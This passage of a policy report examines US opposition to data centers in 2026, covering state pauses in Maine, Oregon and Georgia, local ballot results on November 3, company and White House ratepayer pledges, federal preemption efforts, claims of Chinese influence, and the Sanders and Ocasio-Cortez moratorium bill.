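Maine nearly adopted a statewide pause before New York did. In April 2026, a bill to halt data center development until November 2027 looked likely to become law, according to Axios' *Data center fight hits Georgia politics* (2026). The legislature passed it, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project with strong local and regional support, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban*.

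Data Center Watch said in its report on the first quarter that Maine was one House vote away from a ban. The bill had already passed, so this probably refers to overriding the veto, which takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. It could mean either that the House was a single vote short or that it still had to hold one more roll call. The bill failed over a dispute about one project, and an exemption for that project might have saved the rest of the bill.

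Oregon first froze data center development on state land, then on October 9 extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits, through July 1, 2027, as Barkin and colleagues reported.

National tallies overstate how much state legislatures have done because they count proposals. Linklaters counted more than 300 data center bills, and Axios found that between late 2025 and April 2026, officials in at least 11 states proposed restricting or banning development. Georgia legislators considered roughly 20 measures in 2026, including two moratoriums, and all of them failed. Data Center Watch found that states under both Republican and Democratic control have adopted targeted measures.

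### What Georgia's next governor can do alone

In early December 2026, Georgia governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms told legislators she would sign an executive order pausing tax incentives for data centers and ask them to repeal the sales tax exemption on data center equipment. She didn't mention the one-year moratorium she had promised, though her aides say she is still committed to it (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026, *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms’ first big test*).

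She probably can't impose all of it alone. Local governments control most zoning and permitting in Georgia, and some developers already have approvals and tax deals and have invested a lot of money. Bluestein and colleagues reported that lawyers at Eversheds Sutherland questioned whether a governor could order a statewide moratorium without the legislature. The lawyers thought a temporary or more targeted pause was possible, particularly with the legislature's support.

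New York's order is a possible model for a targeted pause. Georgia also issues air permits for generators, and withholding them would stop many large projects without changing local zoning. But a developer could sue, arguing that state law entitles it to a decision, and a court might agree.

A law would be safer, but it would have to pass a Senate that Republicans still control. Bunch (2026) reported in *Where they stand* that the last legislature couldn't agree on any restrictions, even though members of both parties had seemed eager for them.

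Bottoms has an ally on the Public Service Commission, which voters elect and the governor doesn't control. Commissioner-elect Shelia Edwards supports a data center moratorium and said, "I think it should be longer than a year," in WSB-TV's *Newly elected PSC member supports data center moratorium* (2026). The commission can't block construction, but it can make new power harder or more expensive to get, which may be nearly as effective against a site that needs several hundred megawatts. However, legal limits and the slow pace of energy planning may keep the new majority from changing much soon, according to Law360's *Ga. Utility Board Likely To Tighten Rules For Data Centers*.

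Even an immediate moratorium would come too late for some of its supporters. Todd Pownall, who lives in Dallas, northwest of Atlanta, told WSB-TV that a large data center had already been approved right behind his house. Metro Atlanta has many such projects. In the first half of 2026, it had more data center space under construction than any other US market.

### The case for and against a statewide pause

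The best argument for a statewide pause is that towns are poorly placed to judge the combined effects of many projects, because each council sees one application. No council in New York is responsible for assessing how 12 GW of new demand would affect the grid, or whether several sites can draw on the same river. State Assembly member Anna Kelles made this case in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, where she welcomed a review of cumulative effects before the state issues more permits.

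A statewide pause also keeps towns from competing with each other. If one council demands quieter equipment or full taxes, the developer can go to a neighboring town that asks for less. During a pause, neither town can make a deal until the rules are ready, so the first has less reason to lower its demands.

Supporters sometimes make stronger claims. In a letter the day before Hochul signed her order, Food & Water Watch (2026) and other groups called the growth of data centers one of the worst threats to affordability in New York. The evidence on bills is mixed so far, but uncertainty about the effects of a much larger build-out is a reason to study it first.

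Georgia's outgoing governor, Brian Kemp, called Bottoms's proposal "insane" and pointed to Early County, one of the state's poorest counties, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kemp warns Lance Bottoms’s anti-data center approach dangerous for Georgia* (2026). He also objected that a statewide moratorium would block communities that want a data center, Fox 5 Atlanta's *Warnock, Kemp clash over Georgia data center boom* reported. Mills raised the same objection in Maine.

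The representative complex in the University of Georgia study paid local governments $27.8 million a year after abatements. In Early County, which has just under 11,000 people, the same revenue would be about $2,500 per resident. A one-year delay would cost the county roughly a year of that revenue, but it would lose all of it if the company went to Alabama instead.

That second risk is more serious, because a statewide pause ends the competition between towns but not between states. It also can't keep out effects that cross a border. Data Center Watch reported that Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in nearby Hermantown, Minnesota. Neither Superior nor Wisconsin can stop that project by restricting its own permits.

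In PJM's multistate region, a state that turned away data centers could still pay higher capacity prices because of those built in Virginia, without getting any of the tax revenue. New York and Texas are better placed to act alone, since each has a grid operator that covers only that state.

Republican strategist Katie Frost argued in The Daily Signal's *Data Center Debate Draws Contrast Between Democrats and GOP in Georgia* that a one-year moratorium doesn't solve anything unless a new policy is in place when it ends. New York has at least tied its pause to a study, though the study alone won't set new rules. Bottoms hasn't yet explained what Georgia would do during a one-year pause. It is also too early to tell how much investment New York has lost, because developers waiting for permits are hard to distinguish from those that have quietly given up.

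### When a state overrules its towns

A state can also use its power against local opponents. Local governments have only the authority that state law or the state constitution gives them, and legislators can often take that authority back.

Arizona limits local power indirectly, by making moratoriums hard to justify and letting landowners claim compensation for new limits on land use. Texas gives its counties almost no zoning power, so Hill County's one-year halt may not survive a lawsuit. Texas cities have more authority, but the state can take it away. Voters in Denton banned fracking for oil and gas in November 2014, and about six months later the state passed a law that barred cities from enforcing such bans.

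Some cities have more protection from state limits because their state's constitution lets them govern local affairs. In Colorado, Longmont has capped data centers' energy use at 5% of the regional grid's capacity, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). Longmont could defend the cap as a local matter, though the state could reply that the grid is regional.

West Virginia has gone the furthest in overruling local governments on data centers. Its House Bill 2014, passed in 2025, bars counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise and lighting rules to large data centers that the state certifies. The host county keeps 30% of the property tax from these sites, and half goes toward cutting the state income tax. Nearby residents therefore lose most of the revenue that might have persuaded them to accept a project.

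## Ballot measures and the November 2026 elections

Residents who lose a council vote on a data center, or expect to, can sometimes take the question to the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a list from a website that covers US elections, has examples of each way to do it:

- Initiative: residents write a new rule and collect signatures to put it to a vote. In Janesville, Wisconsin, they proposed that any development costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site should need voters' approval.
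- Referendum: residents collect signatures to challenge a decision the council has already made. In Wilmington, Ohio, they challenged the rezoning of four parcels for a proposed $6 billion data center.
- Referral: the council itself asks the voters. Boulder City, Nevada, asked whether to allow data centers in part of the Eldorado Valley.

Residents proposed most of the local ballot measures on data centers. In September, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) listed 38 for the year, 31 of them from petitions.

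An initiative is the most powerful type of measure because it can add a ban to a city's charter, which the council generally can't change without another public vote. A referendum reverses only one decision. If voters overturn a rezoning, the land keeps its old zoning, but the developer can apply again or look for another site. Nine of the 38 measures were advisory, so officials could ignore the result.

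In most states, residents can hold a referendum on a legislative decision, such as a rezoning, but not on an administrative one, such as a building permit. They therefore have little to overturn when a project is approved by right. A new ban may come too late to stop a developer that already has a vested right to build.

### Getting a question onto the ballot

The country's first anti-data center referendum was apparently held in Port Washington, Wisconsin, on April 7, 2026, according to Katzenberger (2026), in *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America’s first anti-data center referendum*. Responding to a campus planned by Vantage Data Centers, residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval for special tax districts worth or costing more than $10 million. Cities use these districts to finance development. The measure gave voters a say over public money for future data centers but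 didn't ban them.

Many petitions fail before anyone votes. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Marana, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the properties. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives.

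In August, the city council in Trenton, Ohio, rejected a petition for a data center ban in a dispute over who counts as an "elector," according to WYSU's *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?* (2026). The city charter requires signatures from 10% of electors. The Ohio Supreme Court unanimously ordered the city to hold the vote, according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026). The residents might never have gotten a vote if they had lacked money or a willing lawyer.

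A successful petition can also backfire. Residents of Mason, Michigan, thought the city's data center ordinance was too weak and submitted 700 signatures to overturn it. The council repealed the ordinance instead of holding a vote. Mayor Russell Whipple said a pending referendum would have suspended the rules for five months, but after a repeal the council could pass them again at its next meeting.

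Getting a statewide measure on the ballot is much harder. Volunteers in Ohio wanted a constitutional ban on data centers over 25 MW. They had about three months to collect more than 413,000 valid signatures from half of the state's 88 counties, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026). The ban didn't reach the 2026 ballot. A 2027 campaign will probably need even more signatures, because Ohio bases the requirement on votes cast in the last election for governor, and turnout this November set a record (Kasler, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, 2026).

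### What voters decided on November 3

Voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of the 41 local contests on November 3, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the contests. The Ohio percentages in the table are election-night counts from *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026).

| Place | What the measure would do | Result |
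|---|---|---|
| Trenton, Ohio | Ban data centers over 25 MW | Passed, 80% to 20% |
| Perry, Ohio | Make hyperscale developers that want certain tax breaks give financial guarantees | Passed, more than 87% in favor |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Uphold four rezonings for a data center | Failed, about 80% against |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Require an outside review and a hearing for large projects | Failed, 76% against |
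| Sunbury, Ohio | Ban data centers of 25 MW or more | Passed |
| Grove City, Ohio | Require voter approval above 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day | Passed |
| Ashville, Ohio | Uphold terms for the village's talks with the developer EdgeConneX | Failed |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | Require voter approval above $450 million at one site | Passed |
| Boulder City, Nevada | Allow data centers on a particular area of land | Failed |

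The 40 results had very different legal effects. Seventeen were bans, of which five covered all data centers and 12 applied only to large ones or had narrow exceptions. Three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 measures were advisory, including all seven in Illinois. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) therefore overstates the results when it reports that voters everywhere but Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

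Some binding measures may not stop the project that prompted them. Organizers in Trenton hope their ban will keep out an 18-building campus for Amazon Web Services, but it probably won't affect a four-building campus already under construction nearby. Rogelberg reported that Ashville residents voted to block a campus under construction, but Bonatesta describes a narrower ballot question about a document that guides the village's negotiations. Rejecting that document wouldn't necessarily revoke a permit.

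In February, the Janesville council was considering an 800 MW, 11-building data center campus with an estimated cost of $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia (2026). A project of that size now needs a public vote.

Harwood voters rejected the ballot measure 325 to 105. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the measure applied only to future projects and covered other industries too. The city council had already rezoned 320 acres in September 2025 for a project by Applied Digital, the company behind the one in Rapides Parish, so the result wasn't quite a vote for data centers. Mayor Blake Hankey said the measure's requirements would have been a financial burden for such a small city. The measure's supporters blamed the loss largely on an opposing campaign, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot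 Daily News, 2026).

Mahoney also reported that 77% of voters rejected data center development. In most of the places this figure covers, residents had already organized a petition, so it isn't an estimate of national opinion. It also combines questions with opposite wording. Redbud Consulting's results tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), handles this by counting a "no" on allowing data centers as a vote to restrict them.

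### From 17 measures to dozens of cities

In September, Data Center Watch counted 17 ballot measures. After the election, AFP reported that voters in dozens of cities had approved restrictions or bans. Both reports can be roughly right because the number of measures rose quickly.

By August 11, Ballotpedia had identified eight certified local measures and 17 more that might qualify. By September 21, Byrne had counted 38 measures for the year, including 34 scheduled for November 3. The final count for November 3 was 41. Data Center Watch's September figure is less than half of Byrne's, probably because Data Center Watch used an older list or a narrower definition.

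AFP's "dozens" is barely accurate. Voters approved 27 measures, of which two were advisory and 25 changed a local rule. Voters in Wilmington, Boulder City and Ashville also blocked a rezoning, a land use or a set of terms, which brings the total to about 28 places.

Ballotpedia counted at least 50 data center ballot measures in 13 states in 2026. Voters had decided 47 by November 4 and favored tighter controls in 46, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Ballotpedia listed the other three for December: two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

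### Governors and utility regulators

The governors' races could affect far more construction than the local measures. In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa won after promising a complete pause on data center projects, according to Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026), and shares in AI and data center companies fell. In Georgia, Bottoms won after promising a one-year moratorium. *Data centers face uphill battle with incoming Democratic governors* (Merino, 2026) reported that other incoming Democratic governors had also campaigned on regulating the industry.

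Before the election, The Information's *Candidates Backing Data Center Pauses Could Win* estimated that supporters of a pause might win up to 15 governorships. Afterward, The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* counted 12 states where the winning or leading candidate had called for a pause, including Alaska, Georgia, Kansas, Maine, Michigan, New Hampshire, New Mexico, New York, Ohio, Oregon and Texas.

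That list came out before states had certified their results, and it mixes winners with candidates who were only ahead. Later reports call Bottoms and Hinojosa governors-elect, which confirms the results in Georgia and Texas. For the other states, the list still depends on early counts. Even if all 12 candidates won, there wouldn't be 12 new pauses, because New York, Texas and Oregon had frozen some permits before the election.

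Democrats flipped governorships in states with 37% of the country's planned data center capacity, according to *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (Jassem, 2026). *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) gives a different figure because it covers what new governors could pause rather than where the governor's party changed. Both articles appeared within two days of the vote, so neither figure is based on certified results.

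Jassem's 37% is plausible, since Texas alone accounts for close to 30% of SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2028 and Georgia also flipped. But planned capacity is a poor guide to what companies will build. Heatmap reported that Cleanview, the energy data company behind Thomas's estimate, calculated that Hinojosa's pause could affect up to 88.4 GW of planned capacity. That is more than SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2028. Thomas also cautioned that the results don't mean the end of the boom.

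Data centers were also an issue in the election for Georgia's Public Service Commission, where Shelia Edwards won and Democrats gained a majority. Only about ten states elect their utility regulators. In most of the others, the governor appoints them, so a new governor can gradually change who decides on rates and large-load tariffs.

### Whether data centers decided votes

The trade publication DCD attributed the Democrats' big wins to opposition to AI data centers. Heatmap agreed that the election was terrible for the industry but concluded that concern about data centers probably didn't flip many votes. Data Center Watch had earlier found only limited evidence that the issue affects elections.

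Data centers were an issue in campaigns for federal office and governor. According to Heatmap, the Tech Oversight Project, a group run by former Democratic staffers, found paid messages about holding technology companies accountable in 136 of these races. Those races included 74% of the House seats that the Democrats' campaign committee hoped to flip. Many of the ads tied Republicans to data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

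However, the ads show only what campaigns expected to work, and Democrats did well almost everywhere. Bonatesta reported that by November 5 they had gained a net 262 state legislative seats and increased their numbers in 54 chambers across 33 states, while Republicans had not gained members in any chamber. Local data center measures were on the ballot in only 10 states. A national swing that large would have elected many opponents of data centers even if nobody had based their vote on the issue. The swing doesn't rule out an effect, though, since the ads ran in many states and people far from any proposed site also worry about electricity bills.

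The local measures can't settle this either, because a voter can support a ban and still vote for a candidate who favors data centers. If a ban got 80% in a town where Brown got 45%, and the same people voted in both contests, at least 35% of them would have supported the ban but not Brown.

Even if Heatmap is right about the number of votes, the issue could still have decided some close races. If 1% of voters switch from one party to the other, the margin changes by two points, which is enough to reverse a one-point loss.

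An issue can also change policy without changing who wins an election. The pauses in New York and Texas both began before the election. If both candidates promise limits, voters who care about data centers have less reason to change their vote, but the industry still faces new rules.

### What would show an effect

Asking voters in an exit poll which issue mattered most doesn't show whether that issue changed their votes. A loyal Democrat who names data centers, for example, would probably have voted for the Democrat anyway. It would be better to interview the same people months before the election and again afterward, then check whether those who worried about data centers were more likely to switch parties.

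Researchers could also compare precincts, the small areas in which officials count votes. Suppose the Democratic share rose from 40% to 48% in precincts near proposed sites and from 40% to 46% in similar precincts elsewhere. The national swing would account for six points of the eight-point rise near the sites, and data centers might explain the other two. Researchers should compare each result with the previous election for the same office, because a popular senator and an unpopular governor can get very different results in the same place.

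The precincts near proposed sites may also have been changing politically for other reasons. Researchers could reduce this problem by borrowing the method of Schlauch and Greenhill's house price study and comparing those precincts with places where companies announce a project only after the election. If the extra swing were also largest within a few miles of a site and faded with distance, data centers would be a much more convincing explanation.

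A data center is most likely to make a politician lose office in a town election, where one project can dominate the campaign. The votes that removed officials in Warrenton and Cascade Locks are better evidence of this effect than any governor's race in November.

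## How companies and the federal government have responded

Companies were trying to win back local support well before the November elections. A flyer costs them almost nothing compared with redesigning a campus or losing a site, which can cost many millions.

### Advertising, consultation and payments

Microsoft's handout for host communities, *Building Community-First Infrastructure* (2026), lists five promises. Industry associations have spent more on lobbying, partly to present data centers as job creators, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. The same article cites a Brookings Institution report that found data centers create fewer local jobs than many supporters claim.

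Early consultation is riskier for a company because it gives opponents time to organize. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure*, published on January 13, 2026, Microsoft promised to tell utilities early how much power it expects to need and to put liaisons in its major data center communities. GeekWire described the plan as a response to growing opposition. But the plan doesn't specify how much notice residents will get before a vote on a project, and the main complaint in South Fulton was about notice. Pima County's 90-day disclosure rule is a better guarantee because it doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

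A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises money or services to the neighbors. Its value depends on who can enforce it and whether it binds the buyer if the developer sells the site. If only the city signs, residents usually can't sue over a broken promise. The payments can also be small next to the project. In Atlanta, Digital Realty offered $10 million, or 2% of the cost of its $500 million building.

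The Local Control Protection Act, from Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, would require developers to file a legally binding version of these agreements to qualify for federal tax incentives. It would also limit companies' ability to sue towns that reject them, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026).

### Promises to pay for power

Microsoft promised in January, "We'll pay our way to ensure our datacenters don't increase your electricity prices." The company said it would ask utilities and regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving it, and that it would pay for the transmission lines and substations it needs.

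On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI made a joint promise at the White House. The text of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) commits them to:

- build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers and pay its full cost;
- pay for the grid upgrades their sites need;
- negotiate separate rates and pay them whether or not they use the power;
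- hire locally and set up training programs;
- make backup generators available to the grid in emergencies, where possible.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the companies had pledged that new data centers would not raise household electricity prices, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026).

Anthropic was not among the seven signers named in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). In February, it had separately promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centers need and to cover price increases they cause for consumers. Covering price increases goes further than paying for equipment, because a data center can raise the market price of everyone's power. But Anthropic can't cover an increase until someone estimates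 it, and economists disagree about how large these increases are.

The White House pledge is voluntary, as TechInformed noted, and its text contains no penalties, deadlines or outside audits. A household whose bill goes up can't use the pledge to get money back. Its promise to negotiate separate rates matters most, because a rate or contract that a state regulator approves is binding. OpenAI's contract with Georgia Power is an example, though the public can't read its terms.

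In July the White House added 23 governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 data center developers to the pledge, according to MeriTalk. The governors, all Republicans, promised to carry out its principles "to the greatest extent possible." They include Greg Abbott of Texas, who ordered his audit of data centers 11 days after the announcement. The governor of Virginia, which has many data centers, is not among them.

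There is little evidence yet that the pledge has protected anyone. PJM's capacity auction in July 2026, more than four months after the companies signed, brought in very little new supply. The companies may still be keeping their promise, since power plants take years to build and companies can buy power outside the auction, but new supply can't protect households until it arrives.

Microsoft says it has contracted for 7.9 GW of new generation in the Midwestern grid region known as MISO, more than double what it consumes there. But capacity and consumption aren't directly comparable. If all of the new generation were wind and solar running at an average of 30% of capacity, it would supply an average of about 2.4 GW.

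The promise to bring new power also leaves room for on-site gas turbines like those that xAI, one of the signers, runs in Mississippi.

### Promises on water and taxes

Microsoft says it will cut its data centers' water-use intensity, meaning water use relative to the size of its operations, by 40% by 2030. Its total use could still rise. If its operations doubled while intensity fell by 40%, it would use 20% more water.

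The company also promises to return more water than it withdraws, within the same water district. It counts both leak repairs and wetland restoration toward this promise. Repairs help a town that runs short in August much more, because they put water back into its supply immediately, while restored wetlands refill aquifers slowly.

Microsoft plans to publish water use by data center region rather than by site. One region can contain many buildings. The company has built more than 20 data centers around Quincy, Washington, for example, so residents there may not be able to tell how much water the nearest one uses.

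Microsoft worked with Quincy to build a plant that recycles cooling water, and it is paying for more than $25 million of water and sewer work near its data center in Leesburg, Virginia. These projects make its promises more believable, but Microsoft chose the examples itself and hasn't offered an outside audit. OpenAI's plan to use dry cooling in Effingham County, Georgia, would also be easier to rely on if a permit or contract required it.

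Microsoft said it won't ask local governments to lower its property taxes, but its plan doesn't mention state sales tax exemptions. For the representative data center complex in the University of Georgia study, a company that gave up only its property tax abatements would keep about 70% of the value of its tax breaks over five years.

Microsoft cites Quincy as an example of how a town can benefit when data centers pay full taxes. The poverty rate there fell from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023, and county property tax revenue has tripled over two decades. Poverty also fell nationally over that decade, though by much less, and the figures don't separate the data centers' effect from other changes in a growing farm town.

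Microsoft has also said it will stop using NDAs with local governments. This may be its most useful concession to residents, and it does the company little harm unless a competitor or landowner exploits the disclosed information.

### What concessions changed in two disputes

In Saline Township, Michigan, Related Digital won approval for a data center campus through a lawsuit and concessions. The township board voted 4-1 in September 2025 against rezoning farmland for the project. The company sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate land use, and the board settled within weeks under threat of losing in court. The settlement let the campus go ahead and provided about $14 million for local needs such as fire departments and farmland preservation, money that residents wouldn't have had from a simple approval.

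The La Osa developer in Pinal County, Arizona, conceded more. It dropped most of the buildings from its plan and offered to cap its fresh water use at less than a quarter of what a single 200 MW site with evaporative cooling would need. The supervisors still refused the rezoning.

The developer of the 9 GW Stratos project in Utah made its largest concession after it already had approval. Box Elder County commissioners unanimously advanced the project in May 2026 despite protests. In early June, its lead investor, Kevin O'Leary, said the 40,000-acre footprint would shrink by half, citing "alarm surrounding this project" (Fortune, 2026). The remaining 20,000 acres would still cover about 31 square miles, and the smaller site would not necessarily use less power or water.

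AI firms are filing lawsuits to fight local resistance and have already had some success, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. Lawsuits take time and legal fees, though, and a developer that sues its future neighbors can't expect them to trust it. A developer that can't win approval may instead try another town, but moving becomes much more expensive once it has paid for engineering or secured a grid connection.

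### The federal case for building

The Trump administration argues that the country needs data centers for economic growth, national security and competition with China. On August 31, 2026, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that communities should refuse them only if they want to end up "backwards and poor." He wrote that communities that accept them would have far lower taxes and "jobs all over the place," and that China "could not be happier" with the opposition. *Trump rages that angry towns defying his key priority will wind up* (Willis, 2026) reproduced the post.

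Fortune argued that Trump had a point because data center spending has become so important to the economy, but that argument applies mostly to the country as a whole. National growth hardly changes if a company builds in the next county instead, and Trump wrote in the same post that "plenty of other places" want data centers. Locally, Loudoun County's experience supports the claim about taxes better than the one about jobs, since a finished data center employs few people. Neither claim addresses the concerns of residents who live a few hundred yards from the fans.

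Trump's main tool has been federal permitting. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), an order signed in July, seeks faster environmental reviews for large projects and makes federal land available for them. Federal land could matter a lot to local opponents, because local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own property. The order does much less on private land, where the decisive permission usually comes from a local council. The federal rules apply only to data centers above 100 MW, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation.

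The administration has also sided with xAI in court, where the Justice Department tried unsuccessfully to end the NAACP's suit over the company's turbines in Mississippi. The department argued that the data center's AI was critical to the economy and to military operations, according to Traders Union's *U.S. Justice Department seeks dismissal of lawsuit over Mississippi AI facility*.

### Attempts to override states and towns

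Federal orders on data centers don't override state authority over land use, zoning or utilities (Scarboro and Miller, *Federal AI Data Center Policy Meets Resistance from State Lawmakers*, 2026). Congress has more power to override that authority but has been reluctant to use it.

In 2025 the House passed a moratorium on state and local AI rules as part of a budget bill. The Center for American Progress Action, which opposed the moratorium, said it would have blocked rules that restricted AI, including rules on data centers, while allowing rules that made data centers easier to build. The Senate removed the measure by a vote of 99-1. President Trump has since urged Congress to override state AI laws, but in his December 2025 order on the subject he told aides not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

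State moratoriums have increased pressure for stronger federal action. In July, Trump condemned New York's moratorium and said Governor Hochul had political motives (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*). A week after the midterms, Overcash (2026) argued in the opinion piece *How Trump can fight data center bans* that the president already has the legal tools to override state moratoriums. Those tools might work against a particular state permit rule, but a general order on how towns zone private land would be much harder to defend in court.

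Republicans in Congress are also divided. Bresnahan's bill would restrict companies' lawsuits against towns, while one from Representative Michael Baumgartner of Washington State would limit federal court challenges to data center permits. The Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* (2026) reported that a House committee postponed work on Baumgartner's bill at the last minute in March. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, says in *How We Rallied a Big Coalition to Stop a Shady Data Center* that more than 130 organizations signed a letter in under 24 hours opposing a data center bill, apparently Baumgartner's.

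### The claim that China drives the opposition

Some officials and investors say the opposition isn't really local. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed it on foreign propaganda. According to Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, O'Leary claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organizers of protests against Stratos were proxies for the Chinese government, then admitted he had none, and now faces a defamation suit.

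President Trump has taken both sides on whether China is behind opposition to data centers. In June he denied that China was funding it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026). On September 10, when asked on Fox News why communities object, he replied that "a lot of people say that it's a China PR thing."

There is evidence of Chinese attempts to influence the debate. In June, OpenAI reported that a group of ChatGPT accounts originating in China had written English-language posts about data centers raising Americans' electricity costs, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026). OpenAI builds data centers and so has an interest in the dispute, but it can also see account activity that outsiders can't. Owen (2026) argues in *Is China Working Against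 U.S. Data Centers?*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that actors linked to the Chinese Communist Party have amplified opposition in America while China subsidizes its own data centers.

PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, concluded in September 2026 that Trump and other Republicans had exaggerated China's role, according to Newsroom America's summary, *PolitiFact fact-checks Trump's UN claims, China data center influence theory* (2026). It reviewed the main reports behind the claim:

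- A report from the energy advocacy group Power the Future said the Sierra Club was under investigation for secretly taking Chinese and Russian money. PolitiFact found no evidence of a formal investigation or charges.
- A report from the Bitcoin Policy Institute described Chinese propaganda outlets and foreign billionaires trying to shape American opinion on AI. Its author, Sam Lyman, acknowledged that "there is an organic opposition to data centers."

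Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told PolitiFact that Chinese state media mostly praise China's own AI instead of attacking American data centers. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations said that foreign actors exploit the debate but didn't create it, and that evidence of an attempt to influence it doesn't show that the attempt succeeded.

Brandt's distinction is right. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, points out that Heatmap's polls went from an even split in August 2025 to 71% opposed in May 2026, and finds only weak evidence that China had much to do with the change. Foreign accounts can repeat an existing complaint about bills, but they can't get a roomful of residents to attend a hearing in Douglas County. Better evidence of influence would show that opposition grew faster among people who saw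 those accounts' posts than among similar people who didn't.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York want Congress to stop AI data center construction nationwide. They announced their bill on March 25, 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine Democratic cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

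The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would cover any data center that develops or runs AI models at scale. It would also cover any site above 20 MW, whatever its use, that has liquid cooling for individual components or can deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack. Unlike New York's pause, the bill would halt work already under way, and it would also stop upgrades. Based on SemiAnalysis's figures for 2027, it could freeze roughly 25 GW of unfinished projects.

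The moratorium would have no fixed end date. Congress would first have to pass laws that:

- require federal approval of AI products before their release, to make sure they are safe;
- prevent AI from displacing workers and share the wealth it creates;
- keep new data centers from raising utility bills or harming the environment;
- let affected communities approve or reject a project;
- ban subsidies for data centers and require union jobs.

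One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Until then, the Energy Secretary would publish quarterly reports on each site's water and power use, noise, jobs and agreements with governments. Residents could use those reports even if they didn't support the moratorium.

The bill's reasons go well beyond the complaints usually raised at zoning hearings. Its findings quote AI company leaders on mass job losses and cite an estimate by AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's office, describes the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity."

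Data centers are a practical target for people with that worry because they are large, visible and hard to move. The bill would limit the growth of computing power, but companies could still train models in existing data centers and improve their methods.

Companies could also build abroad, so the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. This would make relocation harder, but it wouldn't stop China from using chips it makes itself. Supporters can reply that a pause would give companies a strong reason to help pass safety laws instead of lobbying against them. But the bill requires so much at once that even a Congress that favors regulation could take years to meet its conditions.

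Both versions were still in committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). When the sponsors announced the bill, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

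## Opposition outside the United States

American technology companies build many of their data centers abroad, where they meet similar objections. In November, Ruth Sherlock reported for NPR that activists in different countries are cooperating. "We are coordinated and we are together," one Spaniard said. Amazon is building a data center in Cuarte, Spain, and Sherlock reports that local authorities have approved dozens of projects for large US technology companies and others, enough to transform the region's character.

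The protests themselves and the way earlier disputes ended are better evidence of how much the groups share than an activist's account, because activists have a reason to stress unity.

### Why companies chose Aragón

Cuarte is in Aragón, a dry region of northeastern Spain with about 1.35 million people, less than 3% of the country's population. Companies announced €48 billion of data center investment in Aragón from 2019 to 2025, 70% of the total for Spain, according to Jiménez Martínez and García Domínguez's *Periferias de la nube aragonesa*. That is about €35,500 per resident, although companies don't always build what they announce.

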